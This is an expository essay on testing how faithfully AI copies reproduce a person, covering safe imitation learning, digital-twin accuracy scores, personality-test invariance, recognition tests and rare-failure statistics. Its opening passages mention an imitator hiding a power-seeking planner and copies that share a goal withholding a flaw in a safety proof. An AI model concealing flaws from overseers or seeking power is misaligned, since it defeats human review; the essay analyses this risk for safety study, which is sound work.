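Some people who hope to use imitation agree that a model that only behaves like the researcher isn't safe to scale up, because it might contain a planner whose goal happens to produce similar behaviour. They would rather build an imitator whose objective concerns only its own outputs, so that seeking more computing power wouldn't serve that objective. Their critics question whether this restriction would work.

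The plan can tolerate some kinds of imperfection better than others. Suppose a copy overlooks a fatal flaw in a safety proof 10% of the time. If copies make this mistake independently, three of them will all miss the flaw one time in 1,000. If they share a blind spot from their training, three copies will catch the flaw no more often than one would. If they share a goal that the flaw serves, none of them will report it.

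*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people imitated. It suggests asking a model to predict people who might exist under some condition and could be more capable than anyone in its data. This might produce better research, but there would be no record of a real source to compare the result with.

A copy that worked for a million years would also have to learn from its own discoveries, and the researcher can't demonstrate how to use results she never reached. If the builders add another learning method, such as training by reward, Cohen and Hutter's defence no longer applies. Cohen and Hutter regard advanced systems that plan over long periods as a serious extinction risk.

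### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

A copy could avoid acting on a doubtful hypothesis by asking its source. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does this. It keeps a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy and updates their weights each time it sees her act. At each step, it considers a hypothesis only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all heavier ones.

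The imitator gives each act the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is its probability of asking. For example, if three leading hypotheses about Ruth make different predictions for a letter about a family loan, the imitator has some chance of asking.

| | Lend | Refuse | Lend half | Ask Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
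| Hypothesis A | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Hypothesis B | 50% | 40% | 10% | – |
| Hypothesis C | 20% | 70% | 10% | – |
| What the imitator does | 20% | 30% | 10% | 40% |

If Ruth's true policy is among the leading hypotheses, the imitator never chooses an act on its own more often than she would. A hypothesis about hostile beings or an optimal planner could then make the imitator ask more questions, but couldn't make it do anything Ruth never does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true policy stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, this lower bound is 99%.

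The imitator can still make an unlikely outcome more likely. On any one letter, the imitator's total probability of an act is at most (1 + its probability of asking) times Ruth's probability of that act, because she answers the letters it passes on. These factors multiply across letters, so if the imitator has a 4% probability of asking on each of 100 letters, a disaster could be up to about 50 times as likely as with Ruth. The paper's general theorem holds without a fixed rate of asking, but its limit on the probability of disaster is much looser.

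Its guarantee about the number of questions is also weak. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and N is the number of possible acts, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

N × (24/w + 12) / α³

Asking therefore becomes rarer, although it may never stop. With two possible acts and the values above, the formula limits the number of letters on which the imitator has at least a 10% chance of asking to nearly 5 × 10¹⁸. Lowering α makes the true policy more likely to stay among the leaders, but it steeply raises the limit on questions.

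The paper's toy example needed far fewer queries. The demonstrator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the imitator considered about half a million hypotheses about her choices. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator queried her about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Only three-eighths of the steps involved a client's request, so the imitator queried her on about 4% of those steps.

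The stronger guarantees also assume that the world reacts to an act in the same way whoever chose it. That assumption would be false if readers treated the program's advice differently from Ruth's. Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator in place of an ordinary one when developers train with rewards. In theory this would solve the problem they found, but they couldn't test it because the exact method takes too much computation for realistic copies. Several models trained separately might approximate the list of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

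All the guarantees require Ruth's true policy to be on the list from the start, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is often unrealistic. If the policy is missing, the leading hypotheses may agree on the wrong answer to the letter about the collapsed bank, and the copy will send that answer without asking her.

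## Scoring a copy against the source's own consistency

If Ruth is still available, her newspaper can put the same letters to her and to the copy and count how often they agree. But Ruth wouldn't always agree with herself. If she would repeat her advice only 80% of the time when a letter came in again, nobody should expect a copy to match her every time. Researchers allow for this as follows:

1. Ask the source a set of questions and withhold some of the answers.
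2. Build the copy from the remaining answers and the rest of the record.
3. Have the copy answer the withheld questions, and measure how often it gives the source's answer. This is its accuracy.
4. Ask the source the same questions again after an interval, and measure how often the second answer matches the first. This is the source's self-consistency.
5. Divide the copy's accuracy by the source's self-consistency.

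Researchers divide the copy's accuracy by the source's own consistency and call the result normalised accuracy. If the copy matches Ruth's original advice on 60 of 100 withheld letters, and she matches it on 80 when she answers them again, the copy scores 0.75. A score of 1 means the copy matches her original advice as often as she does.

The score depends on how much time passes before the source is asked again. If the newspaper asks Ruth the next day, she may remember what she wrote, which makes her look more consistent and lowers the copy's score. If it waits five years, she may have changed her mind, which raises the copy's score. A careless source also raises the score. Suppose two copies each match their source on 60% of survey questions. One source repeats 80% of her answers, while the other clicks through without reading and repeats only 60%. The first copy scores 0.75 (60/80) and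 the second scores 1 (60/60), although they were equally accurate.

### Interviews with 1,052 people

The best-known scores of this kind come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The latest version of the paper uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

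To make a copy, the team put a person's interview, survey answers or both into the model's prompt and instructed it to answer as that person. The prompt never included the answer the copy had to predict. The team also compared every survey question with every interview question, a total of 54,694 pairs, and dropped 27 survey questions that more or less repeated an interview question, which left 150.

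| Basis for the answers | Matches with the person's answers | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Copy given demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Copy given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Copy given other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Copy given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 |

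Other researchers often quote lower scores from earlier versions of this work, which used GPT-4o. *Synthetic Personalities* gives 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 with survey answers added and 0.74 for demographic facts. It also gives 0.66 on the economic games. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives about 0.85 for interviews and 0.70 for demographic facts, and notes that 85% is not the raw rate of agreement. Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy next to self-consistency in their main text because they find it clearer.

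The interviews helped partly because people had already given the answer in passing. In a check on 200 participants, the interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A random fifth of the transcript gave 67.1% accuracy, which kept about three-quarters of the full interview's gain over demographic facts. Bullet-point summaries without the person's own wording scored 68.7%, so the gain came mostly from the content of what people said.

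Knowing more about people did not help predict their choices in games involving money. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies built from both interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for copies built from demographic facts. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The copies tended more than people to choose whatever earned the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money is at stake. Similarly, a copy of Ruth built from her columns against lending to relatives may not show what she would do if a relative asked her for a loan.

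Several members of the team have founded or hold shares in companies that sell simulations of people. They report that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the companies were founded, and made the later revisions afterward.

### Answers from 2,058 people

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) recruited the panel whose members also took part in the nineteen studies of digital twins. The 2,058 participants answered 500 written questions in three rounds, a week apart. Of these questions, 88 either came from well-known experiments on errors of judgement or asked whether the participant would buy one of 40 products at a given price. The team gave GPT-4.1-mini a prompt containing the answers to all but these 88 questions, and asked the participants the 88 questions again two to four weeks after the first time.

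The twins scored 71.7% for accuracy and the participants scored 81.7% for self-consistency. Dividing the first by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.88. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 0.72 after the same division. The team tried a dozen variations, including other models, summaries of the record and fine-tuning, and all had an accuracy between 67.9% and 71.9%.

Despite their normalised accuracy of 0.88, the twins fully reproduced the expected effects in only eight of the 16 experiments. In one experiment, participants decided whether to take a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of twins. In another, people's guesses about the number of African countries in the United Nations drifted towards an arbitrary number they had just seen. The twins' guesses did not, because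 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54.

### Scores above 1

An exact copy of a source who acts partly by chance has an expected score of 1, but a worse copy can score higher. The copy that always accepts the magazine's offer matches Ruth 70% of the time, while she matches herself only 58% of the time, so it scores 0.70/0.58 = 1.21.

If each of the source's answers is an independent draw from its probabilities, a copy's expected score can be at most about 1.21 on a yes-or-no question and about 1.62 on a question with five options. A copy reaches the five-option limit by always giving the source's most likely answer, when the source gives that answer 45% of the time and each of the other four equally often.

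No copy described above scored over 1, but the same effect could raise a copy's score from 0.8 to 0.9 without anyone noticing. Park and colleagues' copies were much less variable than people. When the team ran some of them twice, the two runs correlated at 0.98 or higher. One remedy is to ask the copy for the probability of each option, as the team did for 200 participants, and score those probabilities with a proper scoring rule.

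### Scores for knowing nothing about the person

In Park and colleagues' survey, someone who always gave the most common answer would score 0.75 without knowing anything about anybody. Only the range from 0.75 to 1 can therefore show whether a copy knows its source. A fairer score is the share of that range the copy covers:

(copy's accuracy − generic accuracy) / (self-consistency − generic accuracy)

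For the copies with interviews, this is (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50. It is 0.67 for copies with both interviews and survey answers, but only 0.05 for copies with demographic facts, even though their normalised accuracy is 0.76. The fairer score can still exceed 1 because it uses the same measure of self-consistency.

Scores also depend on how researchers count near misses. Park and colleagues count an answer to the General Social Survey as right only if it matches the source's answer exactly. Toubia and colleagues give partial credit for near misses, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a copy that always answers 4 scores at least 50%. This difference helps explain why random guessing scored 59% in Toubia and colleagues' study but 35% in Park and colleagues', and it means the two studies' normalised scores aren't directly comparable.

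Toubia and colleagues' baseline, random guessing, is also easier to beat than a model given no information about the person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, such a model came within 1.4 percentage points of the full twins.

### Correlation within and across people

Correlation can show whether a copy tells people apart, but only if researchers calculate it across people. For their main personality results, Park and colleagues calculated it within each person, comparing the person's five trait scores with the copy's five, and then averaged the results over everyone. Copies that knew only demographic facts scored 0.73 on this measure, but a copy can score well without telling people apart, because most people's profiles look alike. In Toubia and colleagues' sample, for example, the average person scored 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism, so a copy that gave everybody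 the average profile would get the order of the traits right for most of them.

A correlation across people takes one trait at a time and asks whether the people with high scores have copies with high scores. A copy can't do well on this by giving everybody the same profile. The difference is large for the copies built from interviews:

| Correlation with people's own answers | Copies, within a person | Copies, across people | People's retest, within a person | People's retest, across people |
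|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Economic games | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The newspaper needs the correlation across people to judge whether Ruth is more cautious than another columnist, and the correlation within a person to judge whether she is more cautious than she is curious.

Correlations have an established correction for inconsistency, due to the psychologist Charles Spearman. It divides the correlation r between source and copy by the square root of the product of their own retest correlations:

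corrected r = r / √(source's retest correlation × copy's retest correlation)

On survey questions with ordered answers, the copies built from interviews and survey answers correlated 0.64 with people. The retest correlation was 0.76 for people and about 0.98 for the copies, and correcting for both gives 0.74. Dividing 0.64 by 0.76 would give 0.84, which is too high because random variation in people's first answers limits a perfect predictor to a correlation of √0.76, or 0.87, not 0.76.

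### Spread and exaggerated effects

Even a copy that ranks people well can misrepresent them as a group. Park and colleagues measured several such distortions.

| | Copies with demographic facts | Copies with interviews and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
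| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's (median) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The personal record roughly halved each distortion. The copies were still too much alike, and each copy's opinions were too consistent with one another. A copy's politics predicted its other attitudes much better than a real person's politics would.

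The exaggerated effects would lead anyone who used copies to plan an experiment to recruit too few people. In one of the five experiments the team repeated, on how power affects trust, reliably detecting the real effect takes 145 people per group, but a researcher who relied on the copies with the fullest records would recruit only eight per group.

Training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions did better on most of these measures. The prompt included each participant's interview and survey answers. The trained model reached 75.2% accuracy on the survey, 0.79 of the way from the generic guess to people's self-consistency. The same training with only demographic facts in the prompt reached 62.2%. The interviews and survey answers therefore contained useful information about individuals that the untrained copies had not used. But this method works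 only for questions that many other people have already answered.

### The structure of a personality test

A twin's scores on a personality test mean the same as a person's only if the test works the same way for both. The test may use eight or ten questions to measure one trait, such as extraversion. People who agree that they are talkative tend to agree that they are outgoing, and psychologists rely on this pattern when they combine the answers into one score. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) checked whether the twins' answers show the same pattern.

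They tested for two levels of agreement. The weaker, configural invariance, requires the same questions to group together in people and in twins. The stronger, metric invariance, also requires each question to be tied to its group as closely in twins as in people. Gemma-4-31B-it, the best of the four models tested here, reproduced the expected five groups whatever information it had. But no set of twins from any model reached metric invariance. More than half of the questions differed significantly in how closely they were tied to their group, often with a stronger tie in the twins.

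Gemma found the five groups even when the prompt contained only the task, so finding them is not evidence that a twin has captured its source. The model could have learned which questions belong together from the many texts about personality tests in its training data. Information about the person did improve the predictions of individual answers, and a subset of answers closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the full record.

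Zhang and Ma also tested six models on the questions that Toubia and colleagues had withheld. Average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Accuracy also did not reliably predict which model would behave like people in experiments. DeepSeek V3-0324 had the highest accuracy but reproduced only seven of the 16 effects, while the slightly less accurate DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

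In another test, the twins answered questions from a survey that followed people through the Covid pandemic. Telling the twins the date or describing current events hardly changed their accuracy. Gemma's accuracy stayed between 78.4% and 78.8%, even though the models usually recognised the date they were given. Twins like these would be a poor way for a newspaper to learn how Ruth's advice had changed over the same period.

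### Data collected for other purposes

Few sources will give a two-hour interview in order to be copied, but many have already left answers in surveys or company files. *Synthetic Personalities* tested how well such data work, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same households for decades. The study copied 500 participants and withheld 183 questions. It tried 60 combinations of three language models, five amounts of information, two ways of presenting that information, and answering with or without explicit reasoning. This produced over 2.1 million answers.

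Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation across people, 0.590. Both results came from giving the model all the available information as a list of past questions and answers and having it reason explicitly. Turning that list into a narrative summary of the person lowered accuracy for all three models. Reasoning improved the correlation but not the accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed its benefit.

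The correlation of 0.590 is three times the 0.197 that *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found with purpose-made records, but the questions were different, so this doesn't show that the German data make better copies. The German panel covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer often limits another. It is easier to infer from the cost of someone's commute that they have a car than to infer how they would react to a new experiment. The accuracy of 78.8% is a raw figure that gives partial credit for near misses, so it can't be compared with a normalised accuracy or with Park and colleagues' 72.8%.

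### Replacing people in surveys

A company that has twins of its customers may hope to survey fewer customers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* tests whether twins allow this without making the results less reliable. It builds on prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a small sample of people to correct the twins' errors. Suppose 100 people give an average rating of 3.2 while their twins give 3.7, which is 0.5 too high. If the twins of 2,000 other customers average 3.6, the corrected estimate for customers in general is 3.1.

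This removes the twins' average error, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the twins' answers help predict which people will answer high or low. With a very large number of twins and the best possible weighting, n people give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) people without twins, where ρ is the correlation across people between their answers and their twins' answers. A company would need 960 people instead of 1,000 at a correlation of 0.2, and about 650 at 0.59.

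A twin can therefore be inaccurate and still useful. If every twin's rating were two points too high, the company could correct them all after asking a few customers.

The study reconstructed 12 behavioural experiments from Toubia and colleagues' data. The twins could reproduce people's average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average, possibly because many of the tasks had no obvious connection to the participants' profiles. The researchers therefore added a study of what Democrats and Republicans think the other side believes about them, where a person's party should be a good clue to their answers. Newer models and richer profiles improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed. Small samples of people also often failed to give a stable gain in precision.

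This second test corrected the twins using answers from a different sample of people than the one the twins represented. The correction is valid only if the twins make the same errors in both groups. A newspaper that measured errors in its copies of living columnists and used the result to correct a copy of a dead one would have to make the same assumption, with no way to check it.

### A battery of tests for brain emulations

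These methods all score answers to questions, but researchers could measure far more in an emulation of Ruth's brain. Linssen and Koene propose a set of tests at two levels, the activity of the neurons and the behaviour of the person.

At the neural level, testers would compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how closely neurons fire together, and how the network responds to stimuli. Some errors may be easier to find in these measurements than in conversation. For example, if the simulation's time steps are too large, its neurons can fire in artificial synchrony, which gradually disappears as the steps get smaller.

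At the behavioural level, Linssen and Koene borrow tests that psychologists already use on patients:

- Memory: in an N-back task, the subject watches a series of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter shown N steps earlier.
- Reasoning: the Tower of London test measures planning, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well someone changes strategy when the rules change.
- Motor skill: tests range from putting pegs in a board to playing an instrument.
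- Personal memories and expertise: the emulation has to recall specific events from its source's life and show the source's professional knowledge.

Testers would also have to check that their tests are reliable and valid. A reliable test gives consistent results whoever administers it and whichever version they use. Testers can check this partly by splitting the test in half and seeing whether the halves agree. A valid test measures what it is supposed to measure, so two tests of memory should give similar results, and people who score well should have good memory in daily life. Linssen and Koene also recommend comparing the emulation with alternative versions of itself, such as one with smaller time steps. If the two versions score differently, the difference comes from the simulation rather than from Ruth.

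The aim is to match the source rather than to score as high as possible, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. If Ruth scores 70 on an arithmetic test, an emulation that scores 68 is a better copy than one that scores 95. Weaknesses also affect other behaviour. If Ruth is bad at arithmetic, she may advise readers to avoid complicated loans because she can't work them out herself, and a copy that finds them easy might recommend them. The twins that knew the number of African countries and accepted the risky vaccine had much the same fault. Someone who wants a better columnist might prefer the more capable copy, but the extra ability should lower its score for fidelity.

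Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. Researchers haven't agreed on a set of tests for emulations or on a pass mark, and they can't yet interpret most patterns of spikes. Many of the tests also measure abilities that Ruth shares with other people. Her sister might match Ruth's scores for memory, planning and manual skill, and fail only on personal memories and knowledge of the job.

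A faithful copy can fail a test if the pass mark is too strict. Suppose Ruth, the source, remembers 12 words from a list one week and 15 from a similar list the next. If the copy had to remember exactly 12 to pass, Ruth herself would have failed in the second week. The testers should therefore give Ruth each test several times before the scan, and judge the copy by whether its scores have the same average as hers and vary by the same amount.

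## Recognition tests and the limits of sampling

A battery of tests covers only what its designers thought to measure. Ruth's old friends might notice other differences, such as that the copy never teases a pompous reader. In a recognition test, judges read unsigned answers and say whether the source or the copy gave each one.

### Daniel Dennett and his copy

In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) describes an early example, a copy of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In the early 2020s, Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby and David Schwitzgebel made the copy by fine-tuning GPT-3, a long outdated language model, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and put each one to the copy four times. For each question, 25 experts on Dennett's work read the five answers and guessed which was his.

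The experts were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs who took the test did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary research participants, who were asked which answer came from a human philosopher, did little better than chance.

When the question was whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs, 11 of the 25 experts chose the copy's answer, which was that some existing robots arguably have beliefs already. Only five chose Dennett's own answer, that today's smart machines don't have beliefs. For most of his career, Dennett had famously held that even a chess computer has beliefs if treating it that way predicts what it does. He grew more sceptical late in life, but wrote much less about that view.

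The experts compared each answer with the Dennett they knew from his books, and the copy had learned from the same books. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) recommends showing judges a real person alongside the machine, so that they don't have to rely on their mental model of human behaviour. Here, the experts had Dennett's real answer in front of them, but that didn't help because they could identify it only by relying on their mental model of him.

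A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested giving recent writings more weight. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible, but warned that relying too heavily on a small body of text could make the copy's answers strange or unstable.

### Strangers, friends and the source as judges

Strangers and friends can disagree about which copy is best. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made five copies of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. The volunteer and the copies answered 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about personal opinions. Judges ranked the six answers to a question by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who received a short profile.

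The friends ranked the volunteer's real answers first more often than those of any copy, but the strangers clearly preferred one of the copies to the volunteer. That copy could look up old messages but had no training on the volunteer's style, and the friends ranked copies of that kind lowest. If Ruth's newspaper hired strangers to choose among several copies of her, it might end up with one of the worst. But Guo and colleagues studied only one person, with twelve judges and a small language model.

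Friends also make mistakes in recognition tests. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of 12 people. In three-minute text chats, 114 participants talked with either someone they knew or a copy of that person, then said whether they thought their partner was human. The best copies, small models fine-tuned on a person's messages and given a searchable memory, were judged human in 44% of chats. The real people were judged human in only 71%, so even a perfect copy could be expected to fail more than a quarter of the time.

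Judges did better if they often texted with the person or had more experience with AI. Even siblings and close friends struggled if they rarely texted. The editor who has read Ruth's letters for thirty years may therefore be a better judge of her copy than her husband.

Some judges identified the copies by asking about a recent event, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their partner was at that moment. The copies lacked current information, so these questions did little to test whether they had the right character. A builder could fix this by giving the copy the news. In a test of character, the source and the copy should have the same information.

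The source may be too easily convinced that a copy is accurate. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people helped design agents to represent their preferences about energy use at home. Most felt that their agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when the people and their agents separately answered questions about five scenarios, including when to charge an electric car, their agreement was mixed. The agents were more decisive than the people and more similar to one another.

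Fell argues that taking part can increase people's trust in an agent while hiding its errors. The sample is too small to establish how often this happens, but as an easy precaution, Ruth should write her own answer before she sees the copy's. If she reads a fluent reply in her own style first, she may agree with advice she would never have thought of giving.

Hiding which version of a copy wrote each answer also makes the comparison between versions fairer. In *SPeCtrum* (2025), 80 people rated how closely essays by four versions of their agent matched their view of themselves, without knowing which version wrote which essay. A flattering version could still get the highest ratings. If Ruth thinks she is more patient than she is, she may prefer a copy that is too patient.

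### How well the best judge could do

Suppose a judge receives one reply, which is equally likely to come from Ruth or from her copy. P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that Ruth and the copy give to reply a. A judge who knew both would do best by naming whichever of the two was more likely to write that reply. The judge's chance of being right would be

½ Σ max(P(a), Q(a)) = ½ + V/2

where V is the total variation distance between Ruth and the copy. The two sides are equal because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Added up over all replies, the averages come to 1 and the half-gaps come to V.

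For example, V is 0.3 for the copy that always accepts the magazine's monthly offer, which Ruth accepts 70% of the time. The best judge attributes every refusal to Ruth and every acceptance to the copy, and is right 65% of the time.

The table's last column shows how many verdicts a researcher needs to distinguish such a judge from someone tossing a coin. The numbers are based on a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

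| Distance between source and copy (V) | Best judge is right | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 85 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 780 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 78,500 |

Each time V falls by a factor of ten, the number of comparisons needed rises about a hundredfold. If V is 0.1 and the researcher stops after 100 comparisons, the test will miss the difference more than four times in five, even with the best possible judge. Failing to tell the copy from the source in a short test is therefore weak evidence that they are the same.

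Real judges don't know P and Q, so their failure to tell the two apart is even weaker evidence that V is small. If judges are right 65% of the time in the long run, V must be at least 0.3. If they are right only half the time, V could still be large, because the judges may be looking for the wrong thing, as strangers to the source might.

Shi and colleagues' results give a rough lower limit for V. Judges accepted the real people as human 71% of the time and the best copies 44% of the time. The gap between these two rates can't exceed V, so V was probably at least about 0.26 over a three-minute chat.

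Judges can do much better if they see several replies from the same author. Ruth accepts ten monthly offers in a row only 3% of the time, while the copy always accepts all ten. A judge who sees ten months of replies can therefore be right about 99% of the time, compared with 65% for a judge who sees only one reply.

### A test with twenty rounds

Most recognition tests of individuals are far smaller than the table requires. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a copy of its lead author, made using an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. His friends chatted with him and the copy at the same time for up to ten minutes, without knowing which was which, about problems such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The team told the friends they were playing with each other, but when asked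 afterwards, six of the 20 said they had suspected a player might be an AI.

The author's friends picked him correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, or 65%. Guessing would give a result at least this far from 50% about a quarter of the time. Even if his friends could recognise him 65% of the time, a test of 20 rounds would fail to show it about three times in four. The author also had to chat with two friends at once, which may have made him less like himself.

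In another ten rounds, the copy competed with a friend of the author who was pretending to be him. The judge chose the copy seven times. Guessing could also produce this result, and a copy that imitates its source better than a friend does could still be easy to tell from the source.

Wellyanto and colleagues also ran 30 rounds with only human players, all from groups of people who knew each other well. The judges identified the right person in 17, which is again consistent with guessing. Ten minutes of text about a set topic may be too little for people to recognise one another. If Ruth's editor can't tell Ruth from her sister in a test, then a copy of Ruth passing that test proves very little. These judges were also overconfident. Those who chose wrongly put their chance of being right at 72% on average.

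The judges' reasons may be more useful to a builder than their score. Friends complained that the copy used too many emojis, said "let's gooooo" too early in a conversation, and ignored an insult when the author would have pushed back. A builder can check such complaints against the archive, for example by counting emojis in the author's messages and in the copy's.

### Failures too rare to see

A copy that fools every judge might still give ruinous advice in one letter out of a thousand. Suppose the newspaper has the copy answer n letters and finds no ruinous advice. If the copy gives such advice at a rate r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The editor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

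If the copy answers 300 letters without giving ruinous advice, its rate of ruinous advice could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 ruined readers among a million. If the editor finds one ruinous reply in the 300, the rate could be as high as about 1.6%. Ruth gives ruinous advice once in 10,000 letters, so the newspaper would need about 30,000 letters without a ruinous reply to show that the copy is no worse than she is. A copy with 10% more noise than Ruth would give ruinous advice once in 2,800 letters, yet it would get through 300 letters without doing so 90% of the time.

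The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 letters are ten versions each of 30 letters. If the copy treats all ten versions of a letter alike, the editor has only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10%.

The rule also applies only to the mix of situations the sample was drawn from. Suppose one letter in 10,000 is about a collapsed bank, and the copy always gives ruinous advice on those letters. A random sample of 300 letters will contain none of them 97% of the time. The editor will correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, because the true rate is 0.01%. But in the week a large bank fails, half the letters may be about it, and the copy will then give ruinous advice to half the readers who write in.

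A larger random sample is an inefficient way to learn about such letters, because nearly all of it will concern mortgages and brothers-in-law. The newspaper needs tests on subjects that Ruth's record barely covers or omits, and something to compare the copy's answers with.

### Unusual questions

The simplest method is to test the copy on letters that readers never sent. The editor could make up a hundred about failed banks, lottery wins and frozen accounts, and give them to both the copy and the same language model without Ruth's record. If the two give the same advice, the record may have contributed nothing to it. But Ruth might agree with the model, so the editor still needs to know what she would say.

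This method can miss any situation that nobody thinks to ask about, and experts may not know what to ask. Experts generally failed when Peng and colleagues asked them to predict how digital twins would behave in their 19 studies.

If Ruth is alive, her own answer can serve as the reference, but it may not be settled. Fell chose home energy partly because people tend not to have strong views about it, and a person without a strong view may form a preference while answering. The editor should therefore measure Ruth's self-consistency on these questions too. Her answer is also only a prediction of what she would do if a bank really failed.

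If Ruth is dead, the editor can withhold an entire topic. Suppose readers first asked her about online fraud in her twentieth year as a columnist. The editor builds a copy from the first nineteen years of columns and compares its advice about online fraud with hers. This is a harder test than withholding columns at random, because the copy is built without any columns on the topic. However, the underlying language model's training data may have included other writing about online fraud, or even Ruth's columns. A copy that does well on online fraud may also do badly on another topic, such as bank failures.

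Before she dies, Ruth could answer unusual questions and leave the answers in a sealed envelope, along with facts that appear nowhere in her record. Turchin and Sitelew propose testing a copy with secret facts such as passwords. A digital twin can't know a password that nobody has given it, but an accurate emulation of Ruth's brain should know it if she remembered it at the time of the scan. If the emulation knew the password, that would be good evidence that the scan had captured her memories, but not that the copy would give the advice she would have given.

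If neither the record nor an envelope contains Ruth's answer to a question, the best remaining reference is a prediction by people who knew her. The editor should first test them on questions that Ruth did answer, and they should write down their prediction before they see the copy's answer. If they predict her correctly only 60% of the time, their disagreement with the copy is little evidence that the copy differs from her. Dennett's experts show that everyone who knew the source may also have the same outdated picture of that person.

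### Copies from different parts of the record

The editor can also build several copies, each from a different part of the record, and look for questions on which they disagree. One copy might learn from Ruth's early columns, another from her late ones and a third from her private letters. This works even if Ruth is dead or never faced the situation, because the editor compares the copies only with one another.

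With Dennett, this method might have flagged the question about robots. A copy trained on his books from the 1970s and 1980s would probably have said that some machines have beliefs, while a copy trained on his last writings might have denied it. The researchers could have seen from the disagreement that the answer depended on which period of Dennett's thought they wanted to copy, but they couldn't have learned from it which answer he would give that day.

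The copies' answers also vary by chance. Turchin and Sitelew found that copies running on the same language model could perform very differently even with identical prompts. The editor should therefore run each copy several times. If two runs of the early-columns copy disagree as often as the early and late copies do, the disagreement between the early and late copies is not evidence that Ruth changed.

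Agreement between these copies is weaker evidence, as it is with copies trained from different starting points, because the copies share a prior. Each also relies on that prior more than a copy with the full record would. Building the copies on different language models would help, but those models may have learned from many of the same texts. An imitator that asks its source when its hypotheses disagree has the same weakness.

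### Stress tests

In a stress test, someone tries to make the copy fail. A tester might insult it, plead with it, argue for two hours or claim to be Ruth's husband. This can expose a failure much sooner than ordinary readers would. The friend who insulted Wellyanto and colleagues' copy unintentionally ran a small stress test and noticed that the copy didn't defend itself.

A test with no failures doesn't give the editor a failure rate for ordinary use, because the rule of three requires a random sample of that use. A failure shows that the problem can occur, but not how often readers would meet it. The builder then has to find the cause.

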